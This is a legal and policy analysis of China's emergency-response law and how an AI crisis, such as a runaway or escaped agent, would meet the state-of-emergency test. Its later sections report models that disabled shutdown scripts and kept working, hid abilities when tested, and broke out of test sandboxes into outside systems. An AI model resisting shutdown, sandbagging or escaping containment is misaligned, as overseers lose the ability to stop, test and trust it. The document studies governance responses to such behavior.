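The explanation closest to the official record is that leaders thought their ordinary powers were enough. Li told the Standing Committee this, and the office of the Party's commission on law-based governance concluded that epidemic control generally had a legal basis. Guo agreed that the basic laws were in place but criticized them as fragmented and sometimes contradictory, for example on who could requisition property. This explanation also fits the test in Article 69. Wuhan began lifting its strictest measures in early April 2020, so officials could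 say that ordinary measures had brought the outbreak under control.

Many of the measures that worked were not clearly lawful, which weakens this explanation. The Article 69 test is met only when the measures in existing legislation cannot control the danger. If officials may stretch those measures as far as they need to and still call them ordinary, almost no crisis, including one caused by AI, will meet the test.

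The lack of a procedure is a weaker explanation, because Li Peng had declared martial law twice in 1989 without a procedural statute, and the Standing Committee was in session on February 24, 2020. A better version of the argument is that a declaration would have been of little immediate use, since the Standing Committee would have had to write new rules to authorize what local officials were already doing.

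Leaders may also have feared that a declaration would damage public or business confidence, since it would have amounted to an official finding that ordinary measures had failed. Early secrecy makes this believable. Pils describes an internal notice in Wuhan that barred officials from disclosing information without permission. But by the end of January the government had sealed off Wuhan and put every province on its highest response level, and it was openly calling the campaign a war. A formal declaration would probably have added little to the alarm. There is no public evidence that leaders weighed this risk, so this explanation is the most speculative of the four.

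The fourth explanation is that Party command made a declaration unnecessary. The Party set up a central leading group and sent a team to Hubei, and its Politburo Standing Committee met more than ten times in three months to deal with the epidemic and the economy. Guo argues that such centralized leadership can make up for gaps in the law during an emergency. The Party's command is well documented, but the claim that the leadership avoided a declaration because of it is conjecture. 1989 is a counterexample, because Party leaders then backed a formal declaration of martial law. The difference may be that in 1989 they needed the army to take control of a city that was resisting them, while in 2020 local officials and neighborhood committees carried out their orders.

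The first and fourth explanations together seem most likely. Ordinary law was broad enough to justify most measures, and the Party could coordinate the response without a declaration. Pils adds that no institution was independent enough from the Party to enforce legal limits on the government. A declaration would have given the lockdowns a firmer legal basis, but no court or legislature was likely to insist on one.

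## The revised emergency laws and plans, 2023 to 2025

After COVID-19, Chinese lawmakers rewrote the rules for ordinary emergency response and gave officials a clearer legal basis for lockdowns. They barely changed the test for a state of emergency, which the revised Emergency Response Law of 2024 moved from Article 69 to Article 103. The test is met only if ordinary measures are inadequate, so every power that lawmakers added to ordinary response also affects when a state of emergency can be declared.

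### What Article 103 requires

The first paragraph of Article 103, in the NPC Standing Committee's 2024 text, is one long sentence with five requirements:

- An especially serious emergency incident must have occurred. A forecast of one is not enough, but the incident need not have done its damage yet, because Article 2 also covers events that "may cause" serious social harm.
- The incident must pose a major threat to people's lives and property, national security, public safety, the environment or social order. One of these is enough.
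- The response measures in this law and in other laws, regulations and rules must be unable to eliminate the serious social harm, or to effectively control or reduce it.
- There must be a need to enter a state of emergency.
- The NPC Standing Committee or the State Council must make the decision, within the powers and procedures set by the Constitution and other laws.

The requirement of a major threat is easy to meet in any large disaster. The list does not mention the economy, so officials would have to treat a financial collapse as a threat to property or social order.

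Most of the difficulty lies in the requirement that ordinary measures be inadequate. On a strict reading of the Chinese (不能消除或者有效控制、减轻), officials could not declare a state of emergency if ordinary measures reduced the harm at all. On a looser reading, "effectively" (有效) also applies to reducing the harm, so a slight improvement would not rule out a declaration. The looser reading seems better, because almost any response to a disaster reduces the harm a little.

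The sentence also leaves unclear whether officials must try ordinary measures first. It could mean that the measures have been tried and have failed, or that they would fail if tried. The Chinese text does not mark the action as completed, so a well-founded forecast of failure should probably be enough. In a crisis that develops within hours, having to try ordinary measures first could make a declaration come too late.

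Whether a state of emergency is needed is a separate judgment from whether ordinary measures have failed. If the problem is a shortage of vaccines or engineers, for example, extra legal powers may not help, and the case for a declaration is weak. Article 103 also does not require either body to act once the other conditions are met, and it sets no deadline for a decision.

Under the second paragraph, extraordinary measures need a basis in "relevant laws" or in separate Standing Committee rules. The State Council can declare a state of emergency in one city, but the clause does not let it write the extraordinary measures itself. Officials would probably still need an existing statute or a Standing Committee vote before they could go beyond their ordinary powers. The wording supports this reading, since the first paragraph refers to laws, regulations and rules, and the second only to laws.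 However, Chinese drafters sometimes use "laws" loosely, so the contrast is not conclusive.

### A clause that nobody discussed

Wei (2024), in *Emergency Response Law (Revision)*, set out the drafts of December 2021 and December 2023 and the final law of June 28, 2024 side by side. The state of emergency clause is Article 99 in the first draft, Article 102 in the second and Article 103 in the final law. The wording of its two paragraphs is the same in all three versions.

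Lawmakers did change other parts of the law. They deleted the article on state secrets that directly followed it in both drafts, and added one nearby on people who cause harm while escaping danger. They also dropped a longer proposed title for the law. The first draft would have fined organizations at least 1 million yuan if their neglect led to a relatively serious incident. The final law sets the fine at 50,000 to 200,000 yuan, and allows up to 1 million only in especially grave cases.

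The official record does not explain why the clause stayed the same. The NPC Standing Committee's gazette contains the explanation of the 2021 draft and three later reports from the legislature's Constitution and Law Committee. None of them discusses the state of emergency. The reports do show that lawmakers were still changing the draft in the week of the final vote. Some members said then that governments should have to announce the end of an emergency response, and the committee added that duty.

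The reports cover only the main changes, so someone may have raised the subject even though the reports don't mention it. Lin Hongchao and Kong Liangcheng had publicly proposed a lower threshold in 2020, but lawmakers did not include it in either draft or the final law. The most likely reason is that the drafters saw their task as fixing ordinary emergency response. The 2021 explanation described the law as the basic, comprehensive statute for managing emergency incidents and said the revision would keep it that way.

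### How far ordinary response now reaches

The same explanation briefly mentioned that the draft added limits on movement and "closed management" (封闭管理) to the list of response measures. Both are now in Article 73, so officials who confine people to their homes no longer have to rely on the phrase "other control measures". The law does not define closed management, but after the pandemic few officials would doubt that it includes sealing a residential compound.

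Two other statutes extended ordinary powers further. The revised Border Health and Quarantine Law took effect in January 2025, and the Public Health Emergency Response Law, which the NPC Standing Committee adopted in September 2025, took effect on November 1 that year. The table lists the strongest ordinary powers as of December 2026, none of which requires a state of emergency. They include one in the Cybersecurity Law.

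| Power | Who may use it | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Close places at risk before an incident happens | Local governments from county level up, after a red or orange warning | Emergency Response Law, Art. 67 |
| Limit movement and impose closed management | The government leading the response | Emergency Response Law, Art. 73 |
| Require people with special expertise to provide services | The government leading the response | Emergency Response Law, Art. 73 |
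| Requisition equipment, facilities, sites and vehicles | Governments from county level up, and their departments | Emergency Response Law, Arts. 12, 76 |
| Demand information needed for the response | Governments from county level up, and their departments | Emergency Response Law, Art. 83 |
| Intervene in prices | State Council and provincial governments, after a warning | Emergency Response Law, Art. 68; Price Law |
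| Control power, fuel and water supplies in a given area | The government handling a social safety incident | Emergency Response Law, Art. 74 |
| Take "necessary" measures when an incident seriously disrupts the economy | State Council, or a department that it authorizes | Emergency Response Law, Art. 75 |
| Requisition property nationwide in a health emergency | State Council and its departments | Public Health Emergency Response Law, Art. 44 |
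| Close ports of entry or parts of the border in a major outbreak | State Council | Border Health and Quarantine Law, Art. 36 |
| Restrict network communications in specified regions | State Council, or others with its approval | Cybersecurity Law, Art. 60 |

Several of these provisions are open-ended. Article 73 ends with "necessary measures" to prevent further incidents, and Article 36 of the border law lets the State Council order other necessary measures. Changhao Wei (2024) reported in *June 2024*, a newsletter on the legislature, that lawmakers deleted from the border bill an article that would have allowed harsher steps, such as barring foreigners from particular countries. The deletion probably made little difference, because the State Council could still order such steps under the general wording.

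Property owners gained some protection because the final Emergency Response Law allows only requisition, while the first draft also allowed expropriation. Some members of the Standing Committee wanted detailed rules on procedure, compensation and the time for return, but the Constitution and Law Committee left these to local governments. The national emergency plan of 2025 still lets officials expropriate property "according to law". The plan cannot supply the legal basis by itself, so officials would have to find one in a statute other than the Emergency Response Law.

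The 2024 law also settled the dispute over whether orders from command headquarters are binding. Under Article 20, they have the same force as orders of the government that set up the headquarters, and that government is legally responsible for them. Headquarters must also file their orders with the standing committee of the local people's congress.

The public health law does not mention a state of emergency. Under its Article 2, the infectious diseases law takes precedence on major epidemics, and where neither that law nor the public health law has a rule, the Emergency Response Law applies. A pandemic that ordinary measures could not control would therefore fall under Article 103 of the Emergency Response Law.

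The public health law does, however, let health authorities fine individuals up to 1,000 yuan, and organizations up to 20,000, for refusing to carry out lawful response measures, a penalty officials lacked in 2020. In a health emergency, officials therefore have less need for the disputed "state of emergency" offense in the public security law, though police can still punish conduct that breaks that law.

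The revision also improved safeguards. When governments start a response, they must state its level, expected duration and measures. They must adjust the measures as circumstances change, and afterwards destroy personal data unless they need it as evidence or for an investigation. Changhao Wei called the new general principles "laudable improvements" but doubted that officials would follow them faithfully in a real emergency, given what they did during COVID-19. The doubt is fair because the revision created no new independent body to enforce the limits.

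### Restricting networks

The power to restrict networks is in Article 60 of the Cybersecurity Law, as translated by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. It was in Article 58 until an amendment took effect in January 2026. Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law* shows the same two-place shift for the article on user information, from 40 to 42.

Article 60 allows the authorities to take "temporary measures such as restrictions on network communications" in specified regions to safeguard national security and public order, or to deal with a major social safety incident. The State Council must decide on the measures or approve them. In the translation, these two purposes are alternative grounds. If officials instead required both, they could not use the power for a purely technical accident that caused no disorder.

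The article sets no maximum duration or region size, so the State Council could apparently restrict communications across a whole province, although it cannot declare a state of emergency there. "Specified regions" suggests less than the whole country, but the article does not explicitly prevent the State Council from naming many regions at once.

The power covers communications but not the computers themselves. Cutting a data center's connections might contain a harmful program without stopping it. To stop the machines, officials would have to use the Emergency Response Law, which lets them ban the use of equipment after an accident, or control the electricity supply after a social safety incident. Article 59 of the Cybersecurity Law applies the Emergency Response Law to any emergency incident that results from a cybersecurity incident. If those measures also failed, Article 103 of the Emergency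 Response Law would apply as it does to other emergencies.

### Central command under the 2025 plan

The National Overall Emergency Plan sets out who commands the response to an emergency incident. Xinhua published its main contents on February 25, 2025. The Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued the plan jointly, replacing one that the State Council alone had put into effect in 2005.

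The Emergency Response Law leaves decisions on especially serious incidents to the State Council, but under the plan the central Party leadership and the State Council make these decisions together. They can set up a national command headquarters and choose its leader. Its members come from central Party, government and military departments and from the affected localities. This allows a joint civilian and military command without a declared state of emergency.

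Local authorities normally take command first. The provincial Party committee and government direct the response to a serious or especially serious incident, city authorities handle relatively serious ones, and counties handle common ones. If an incident exceeds local capacity, the next level up provides support or takes over coordination. A national headquarters takes command "when necessary", which the plan does not define.

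The plan also fills in some details that the Emergency Response Law leaves open:

- Social safety incidents have separate grading rules. This makes it easier to see how a riot or a terrorist attack could count as "especially serious" under Article 103, although the law's own grading rule leaves out such incidents.
- Cybersecurity, data security and information security incidents are accident disasters. The Party's central cyberspace office coordinates the response to them.
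- Local authorities must report at once any event that could become serious or especially serious, even if it does not yet meet the threshold.
- After a warning, officials can seal off areas and suspend classes, business, production and transport when necessary, as long as they act according to law.

Under the plan, officials should "decisively" raise the response level (果断提级响应) for extreme events that are unlikely, dangerous and outside normal experience. The highest step in the published text is central command at the top response level, which is still ordinary response. The text gives detailed guidance on ordinary response but none on when to consider a state of emergency or ask for a declaration. The full plan or a more specialized one might include such guidance.

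### Passing laws in a hurry

A state of emergency might require new legislation within days, because no statute lists extraordinary measures for most kinds of crisis. The NPC made it easier to legislate that quickly when it amended the Legislation Law on March 13, 2023, by 2,924 votes to 12 with 11 abstentions, according to NPC Observer's *Legislation Law of the People’s Republic of China*.

According to NPC Observer's *Constitutional Review in Lawmaking and Emergency Legislation* (2022), the amendment to Article 33 allows the Standing Committee to vote on a bill after a single review in an emergency. The Committee normally reviews a bill at three separate sessions before voting. Two are enough if there is broad agreement, and one is enough if the bill is also very narrow or only amends part of a law. The drafters' explanation indicates that the emergency exception applies even to a broad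 or disputed bill.

The amendment does not define an emergency. It uses a different Chinese term from the constitutional "state of emergency", and the Standing Committee can use the faster route without any prior declaration. NPC Observer warned that new laws could pass without public comment and perhaps without any notice. NDTV's *China Parliament Approves Changes To Speed Up 'Emergency' Laws* (2023) reported similar concerns among analysts about public debate and scrutiny.

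For a state of emergency, the Standing Committee could now write rules on extraordinary measures and adopt them at the same session. It may have been able to do this before 2023 for narrow rules on which its members largely agreed, since it already used single reviews for most decisions that resemble legislation. The new ground for a single review matters most for long or controversial rules.

The committee still has to meet, and the new ground for a single review does not require it to meet sooner than usual. The amendment would not have helped the members who tried to force a session in 1989.

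Faster lawmaking could also make a declared state of emergency less likely. If officials lacked a power in a crisis, the Standing Committee could add it to an ordinary statute within days instead of declaring one. The Constitution would still limit what the new law could contain, but the Standing Committee interprets the Constitution.

### Why the threshold is harder to reach

Under Article 103, officials have to try, or at least consider, every measure in existing laws, regulations and rules before they can conclude that ordinary measures are inadequate. As that body of law grows, they have more to try or consider. A city government imposing a lockdown today could cite Article 73 for closed management, Article 20 for the orders of its command headquarters, and the public health law for fines. Each provision removes a legal doubt that existed in 2020 and was a possible reason to declare a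 state of emergency.

A state of emergency is still possible, because the test is about the harm, and officials can use every power they have and still fail to control a disease or restore a power grid. But the requirement that a declaration be needed becomes harder to meet. The broader the ordinary powers are, the more likely it is that a response has failed because the government lacked people, equipment or knowledge. A declaration would add legal authority but would not make up for those shortages.

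A state of emergency would still be useful where ordinary law sets a firm limit, for example if officials wanted to detain people for longer than normally allowed or override a right that another statute protects. Such cases are more likely in a political crisis than in a technical one. This is an inference from the texts, and Chinese officials have not published a view on it.

There is a good argument for keeping the threshold for declaring a state of emergency high, because ordinary response has clearer safeguards and may protect citizens better. The drawback is that a government can now confine a whole city under a statute that expressly allows it, without the Standing Committee or the State Council having to formally find that the situation is exceptional.

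## AI in Chinese emergency planning, 2024 to 2026

While lawmakers were rewriting the emergency statutes, Chinese regulators and technical experts began to plan for emergencies caused by AI. Almost all of this planning concerns ordinary emergency response, and much of it deals with what AI companies should do. There is much less planning for what happens if those measures fail.

### Xi's call for an emergency system

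In September 2024 an international group of experts called on governments to set up institutions for AI "emergency preparedness". The signatories included Xue Lan, who chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) describes the official steps that followed. In February 2025 the National Overall Emergency Plan listed AI security with earthquakes and infectious diseases among the areas that need "mass monitoring and prevention". In April Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session that China should "establish systems for technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response". The State Council then promised, in a white paper on national security, a "rapid, effective response" to risks from new technologies such as AI.

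The list in the plan is fairly weak evidence that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic AI risks, though Zhang and colleagues read it that way. Officials evidently wanted people to watch for AI incidents, but they may not have expected one to do as much damage as an earthquake. Xi's instruction is stronger evidence because of his position, but the quoted words do not specify which body should respond or what legal powers it should use.

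Xi returned to the subject in July 2026, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. He said that AI should "always remain under human control" and that the authorities should pay close attention to its risks, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Reuters reported no new proposal on emergency response.

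### Three versions of the safety framework

The main official catalogue of AI risks is the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, a national cybersecurity standards committee, published the first version on September 9, 2024. The committee works under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. The introduction, reproduced in SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), presents the framework as a way to carry out China's Global AI Governance Initiative and build consensus among governments, companies and researchers.

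The framework has included loss of control as a future possibility from the start. In 2024, TC260 wrote that it could not rule out an AI system that obtained outside resources, copied itself, became self-aware and competed with humans for control. The September 2025 version added that such a system might emerge after a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence, and made "preventing loss of control" a principle of governance. According to The Straits Times, an expert commentary on the regulator's website said the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

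The 2025 version of the framework called for circuit breakers and "one-click control" in "extreme situations", and for people to keep the final say at critical stages (Sheehan and Singer, 2025, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*). These design features would help only if a developer had built them in beforehand. The framework is not binding, so it cannot give any official the power to order their use. Sheehan and Singer do expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards and rules faster than the United States would.

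TC260 released version 3.0 on September 14, 2026, at the opening of the annual cybersecurity week. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reported that research institutes, companies and technical bodies linked to the regulator helped write it. The tone is more urgent, and the preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes AI as already speeding up its own development through recursive self-improvement. It calls for vigilance about whether the speed and direction of progress will exceed what people can foresee and control.

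The framework now reports as fact some of the behavior that TC260 had treated as hypothetical in 2024. According to a box on unexpected autonomous behavior, some models changed or disabled the shutdown script and kept working after a user told them to shut down. Others hid their abilities when they recognized a test, or broke out of an isolated test environment into real outside systems. Reuters described two escapes from that summer: OpenAI agents intruded into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and Kimi K3, a Chinese model, got around a British government testing sandbox.

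TC260 concludes that such behavior makes it harder to interrupt AI systems and to trust safety tests. In an emergency, officials would probably begin by ordering a company to switch the system off, but the order would achieve little if the company's own controls no longer worked.

TC260 also warns that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, could start cyberattacks that nobody ordered and cause large-scale incidents without warning. Under the Emergency Response Law, local governments need a red or orange warning to be in place before they can close at-risk places ahead of an incident. A sudden attack would leave no time for such closures, though officials could still use the powers that apply once an incident has begun.

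Principle 1.5, the most relevant to emergencies, calls for a system of laws, technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response so that AI always stays under human control. The wording closely follows Xi's statements of April 2025 and July 2026. The principle does not assign the response to a particular state organ or mention a state of emergency or mobilization. Another principle calls for timely measures against risks to national security and human survival, also without naming who should take them.

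State media described version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework as leaving much of the emergency work to companies. According to CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), government departments concentrate on rules, standards and monitoring, while companies have the main responsibility for safety. The framework calls on companies to improve their internal management and emergency procedures so that they can detect, locate and deal with problems. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng said that version 3.0 is not mandatory but that regulators may use it as a benchmark.

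### The emergency response guidelines

TC260 also published more detailed guidelines for emergencies involving generative AI services, in draft in December 2024 and in final form in September 2025. *AI Safety in China #23*, a newsletter from the Beijing-based social enterprise Concordia AI, describes three types of incident: harmful content, data security failures such as leaks and poisoned training data, and cyberattacks such as tampering with a model. Zhang and colleagues count ten categories, taken from an existing national standard. The two counts probably reflect different ways of grouping the same incidents.

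The guidelines grade severity by the importance of the affected services or data, the business losses and the harm to society. There are four grades:

- Level 1, especially major, includes large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security.
- Level 2, major, includes a mass leak of sensitive personal data.
- Level 3 is significant.
- Level 4 is general.

These grades closely resemble those in the Emergency Response Law, where "especially serious" is also the highest. But TC260 does not set the statutory thresholds, so a Level 1 incident under its guidelines would not automatically count as "especially serious" under Article 103. Level 1 here refers to the severity of the incident, unlike the Level I response that provinces started against COVID-19.

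The example Concordia AI gives for the guidelines' highest grade concerns false information, not deaths or damaged infrastructure. Concordia AI found only brief references to AI-driven cyberattacks and nothing on loss of control or other dangerous misuse. It still expects the guidelines to help with more extreme risks later, because companies will have response teams, regular drills and a channel for reporting to regulators. That seems right for incidents a company can contain. A company that had lost control of its model would need outside help, and the guidelines' main tools, such as suspending the service or retraining the model, depend on the company still being in control.

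### Frontier safety policies and the four phases

Zhang and colleagues try to fill the gap on catastrophic risks by proposing that Chinese developers adopt frontier safety policies. In such a policy, a developer commits in advance to specific safeguards if a model reaches a specific level of dangerous capability, such as being able to help someone build a biological weapon. Their paper first appeared in late 2025 as *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, and they revised and retitled it for a conference in June 2026.

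The paper fits this idea into the four phases of the Emergency Response Law, which TC260's guidelines also follow. It places setting thresholds and planning safeguards under prevention and preparedness, and regularly testing whether models are near a threshold under monitoring and early warning. The table compares the guidelines with the paper's proposed measures for each phase.

| Phase | TC260's guidelines for companies | Measures proposed by Zhang and colleagues |
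|---|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Form response teams; set escalation procedures; hold training and drills | Tie safeguards to capability thresholds; share information about threats; open direct channels to the authorities |
| Monitoring and early warning | Monitor inputs, outputs, model parameters and traffic in real time | Test for dangerous capabilities; watch for suspicious queries; look for signs that an AI system is copying itself |
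| Response and rescue | Classify the incident; activate the plan; suspend the service or retrain the model; report to regulators | Restrict public and internal access to the model; cut off its computing hardware; bring in outside experts |
| Recovery and reconstruction | Audit the response; update plans and manuals | Investigate without assigning blame; update safety policies; rehearse past incidents |

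The paper compares capability tests to seismic monitoring. The comparison is loose, because an earthquake alert follows a tremor that has already started, while a capability test shows only what a model could do. The tests are more like a survey of fault lines, which is valuable for planning but would not show that an emergency had begun.

Zhang and colleagues would make frontier safety policies compulsory through China's existing registration system. Since 2023, providers of public AI services that could influence public opinion have had to register and pass a security assessment. A 2025 national standard covers 31 kinds of risk, most of them far from catastrophic. Under their proposal, providers could register only if they had a frontier safety policy and passed tests for dangerous capabilities. They point out that a February 2024 draft of the standard already included instructions for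 providers to pay attention to self-replication, malware, and biological and chemical weapons.

This proposal is practical because it adds to a procedure that companies already follow. Its main weakness is that registration applies when a company offers a service to the public, and a developer could lose control of a model during internal testing, before applying to register it.

Voluntary commitments have a mixed record. Seventeen Chinese companies signed safety commitments in December 2024, including a promise to fix vulnerabilities promptly. But none of the three Chinese companies that agreed at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks had done so, and only three of the thirteen Chinese developers in a Concordia AI survey cited by the paper had published the results of risk evaluations. Western companies have also fallen short. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a commitment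 to pause development, which the paper treats as a reason to write such policies into law.

The paper covers only ordinary emergency response. Its stated focus is more on prevention than on response, and it acknowledges that frontier safety policies mainly serve the first two phases. The body of the paper never mentions a state of emergency or discusses when the government should take over from a company. This is a reasonable limit for a paper about prevention. However, the paper defines an AI catastrophe as causing at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage, which it describes as consistent with the top tier of China's disaster relief plan. An event on that scale could plausibly be "especially serious", so the omitted question would arise in the cases the paper is most concerned with.

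### AI agents as an early test

In early 2026, companies and local governments in China rapidly adopted OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. The national computer emergency response center warned that the agent might misunderstand instructions and delete emails or important production data. The authorities restricted its use in state-owned companies and government agencies, and an industry alliance told organizations to monitor agents in real time and shut down any that behaved abnormally. Zhang and colleagues see this as a limited but real case of AI acting against its user's intentions. The response consisted mainly of warnings and restrictions on use, and the episode did not require stronger measures.

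In May 2026 the internet regulator and other bodies jointly issued guidelines on AI agents. Under the guidelines, developers must get better at detecting, interrupting and blocking improper behavior by agents, and at recovering from it. Users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, alongside data poisoning and system vulnerabilities.

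Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition of AI loss of control in Chinese writing. In general usage, the term can mean that a machine no longer follows set rules or human wishes, or that people can no longer manage it. An agent that deletes the wrong files fits the first meaning even if its user can turn it off immediately. If lawmakers made loss of control a legal trigger for emergency powers, they would have to decide whether such minor failures counted.

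### A governable technology or a threat to survival

Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). For example, a November 2025 report from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, ranked risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* explains that the report gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority because, though it would be very severe, it was unlikely in the near term. Data leaks from chatbots in some industries ranked higher. The academy still recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation for loss of control.

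State Security Minister Chen Yixin also treated AI as a danger that better administration could manage. In a September 2026 article in the internet regulator's magazine, he called for faster legislation, stronger security reviews, closer coordination between departments, and a platform to monitor AI risks and give early warnings. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reported no call for exceptional powers.

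Most of the threats in Chen's article come from people who use AI. He wrote about hostile forces spreading rumors, foreign intelligence agencies collecting data, and countries that can find weaknesses in China's critical infrastructure. Reuters reported that he named models from Anthropic and OpenAI as possible dangers to that infrastructure. This view could be expected from a minister responsible for counterintelligence, but it suggests that in a crisis the security services might suspect a foreign attack before they considered an AI system acting on its own. That would push the response toward national security law and possibly toward mobilization, although Chen did not go that far in his reported remarks.

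Other Chinese experts have asked officials to plan for something much worse. Weng Chunlu, a doctoral student at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials, uses the image of a "Chernobyl accident" in AI in *从二阶防控到四阶规避* (2025). Weng argues that existing research treats AI too much like an ordinary social risk, and calls for safety thresholds, worst-case planning and backup systems. In November 2025, an expert committee of the World Internet Conference, which the internet regulator organizes, wrote that AI could endanger "even human survival". The committee proposed international emergency protocols for suspending risky experiments and halting model deployment. The official summaries of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI, so Concordia AI judged that experts, rather than political leaders, were driving the discussion.

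Concern about loss of control has since also reached China's highest-level political messaging, according to The Straits Times, which cited Xi's July speech. But as reported, Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control, not of threats to survival.

The two views are closer than they look. TC260's 2026 framework calls innovation the first priority but also lists threats to human survival, and someone can believe that AI is governable only if the state prepares for extreme cases. They disagree mainly about how soon such cases might arise. The academy's 2025 ranking looks dated on this point because it relied on such cases being unlikely in the near term, and TC260 has since reported models that resisted shutdown and broke into outside systems. None of those incidents was a catastrophe, but they make it harder to justify delaying plans for one.

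The warnings have not yet led to corresponding emergency powers. Speeches and non-binding frameworks do not give anyone legal authority to shut down a data center, for example.

### The missing AI law

A national AI law would be the obvious place for such powers, but China's legislature has been slow to write one. The State Council first announced plans for an AI law in 2023. Later legislative plans were vaguer, and Concordia AI concluded in late 2025 that a comprehensive law was still under consideration but not urgent. Two groups of scholars have written model laws.

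In the meantime, the legislature added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. The amendments, described in Inside Privacy's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law and Incident Reporting Regime*, took effect on January 1, 2026. Article 20 commits the state to support AI research and to improve ethical rules, risk monitoring and safety oversight. It is in the chapter on support and promotion, and Concordia AI found that it created no new binding duties for AI developers.

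In August 2026 Sun Xiaobo, the senior foreign ministry official responsible for AI, told a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up its research on AI legislation. Chen asked for faster progress in September. These statements suggest that a broader law has become a higher priority, but neither Sun nor Chen is reported to have given a date for a draft or said whether it would contain emergency powers.

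Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences who led one of the model laws, has proposed a legal "safety valve" that would let the State Council temporarily suspend the development or deployment of specific high-risk AI technologies. In an essay that Concordia AI summarized in late 2025, he argued that superintelligent AI could threaten human survival, and he called for strict conditions on the power to prevent abuse. He conceded that Chinese legal scholars do not agree on whether the country needs a comprehensive AI law.

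Zhou's safety valve comes closer to an exceptional power than anything in TC260's guidelines or the paper by Zhang and colleagues. It would let the central government stop a whole line of technology across the country, possibly before any harm had occurred. But as summarized, it would be a separate power under an AI law and would not require a declared state of emergency. If lawmakers adopted it, it would add to the ordinary measures that officials must consider before any declaration under Article 103.

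Chinese experts have connected AI with mobilization more directly, but mainly as a resource for the state, as Xu Kui and Li Weihai did in their interview on the 2026 mobilization law. TC260's framework includes the danger that foreign countries could cut off China's supply of chips, software and tools. This is one AI-related danger that fits the wording of the mobilization law quite well, because a cutoff could threaten "development interests" without any AI system malfunctioning. The link is an inference, since TC260's passage on supply chains does not mention mobilization.

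## When an AI crisis would meet the test for a state of emergency

No Chinese official appears to have said publicly when a crisis caused by AI would justify a state of emergency. The drafters of Article 103 of the Emergency Response Law did not have AI in mind, but the article applies to any especially serious incident, so its test can be applied to an AI crisis. The conclusions here are legal analysis, and leaders in a real crisis could read the law differently.

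Four hypothetical cases cover most of the range:

- The escape: an AI agent breaks out of a Chinese company's test environment, copies itself to rented servers and gets into another company's systems, but does little damage.
- The blackout: criminals use AI agents to stop electricity and electronic payments in several cities of one province.
- The runaway system: an AI system spreads through computers across the country, its operators cannot shut it down, and shortages and rumors lead to rioting.
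- The foreign attack: the same thing happens as in the blackout, but investigators attribute it to a foreign government.

| | Escape | Blackout | Runaway system | Foreign attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has an especially serious incident occurred? | No | Yes, if the outage lasts | Yes | Yes, if the outage lasts |
| Is there a major threat to a protected interest? | Not yet | Yes, to lives, property and social order | Yes, to almost all of them | Yes, including national security |
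| Are ordinary measures inadequate? | No | Probably not | Probably | Probably not |
| Is a state of emergency necessary? | No | Probably not | Possibly | Probably not, because mobilization fits better |
| Who could declare one? | No one, because the test is not met | State Council | NPC Standing Committee | State Council |
| Likely regime | Ordinary response | Ordinary response at the highest level | Ordinary response first, then possibly a state of emergency | Ordinary response first, then possibly partial mobilization |
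| Who decides on that regime? | Local government and the internet regulator | State Council, with the central Party leadership | State Council first, then the Standing Committee | State Council first, then the Standing Committee |

### An escape with little damage

The first case resembles a real event reported by The Straits Times. In July 2026, escaped OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face then analyzed the intrusion with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, because more tightly restricted US models had been less useful.

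In China, such an escape would probably be a cybersecurity incident. The Cyberspace Administration of China explained that its reporting rules, in force since November 2025, cover software faults as well as attacks, so it would not matter whether the agent had malfunctioned or someone had directed it. But to meet the definition, an event must harm a network, its data or its services, and must also negatively affect the state, society or the economy. If the agent only copied itself to a few rented servers, that might not count as an incident.

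If it did count, the authorities could use Article 57 of the Cybersecurity Law (in CSET's translation) to make the operator take technical measures against the danger. Provincial departments could also summon the head of the company for an interview.

Article 103 would not apply because nothing especially serious would have happened. Officials could argue that the law covers incidents that "may cause" serious harm. That would justify starting an ordinary response early, but it would be weak grounds for declaring a state of emergency, because officials would have to show that ordinary measures could not control the danger when they had barely tried any.

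Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when losing control of an AI system should trigger an emergency response, in a report for the research organization RAND titled *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*. Article 103 does not supply one, because its test depends on harm to society rather than on how far people have lost control. The report also warns that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. Strong measures would therefore work best early on, when the legal case for them is weakest, and may no longer work by the time the harm is serious enough to satisfy Article 103.

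### A blackout in one province

A long outage of electricity and payments would quickly threaten lives, property and social order. Whether it counted as "especially serious" would depend on grading standards. For the purpose of fines, Article 61 of the Cybersecurity Law treats the loss of the main functions of critical information infrastructure as an "exceptionally severe" consequence, and the law lists energy and finance as critical sectors. It would therefore be odd for officials to give the same event a low grade under the Emergency Response Law.

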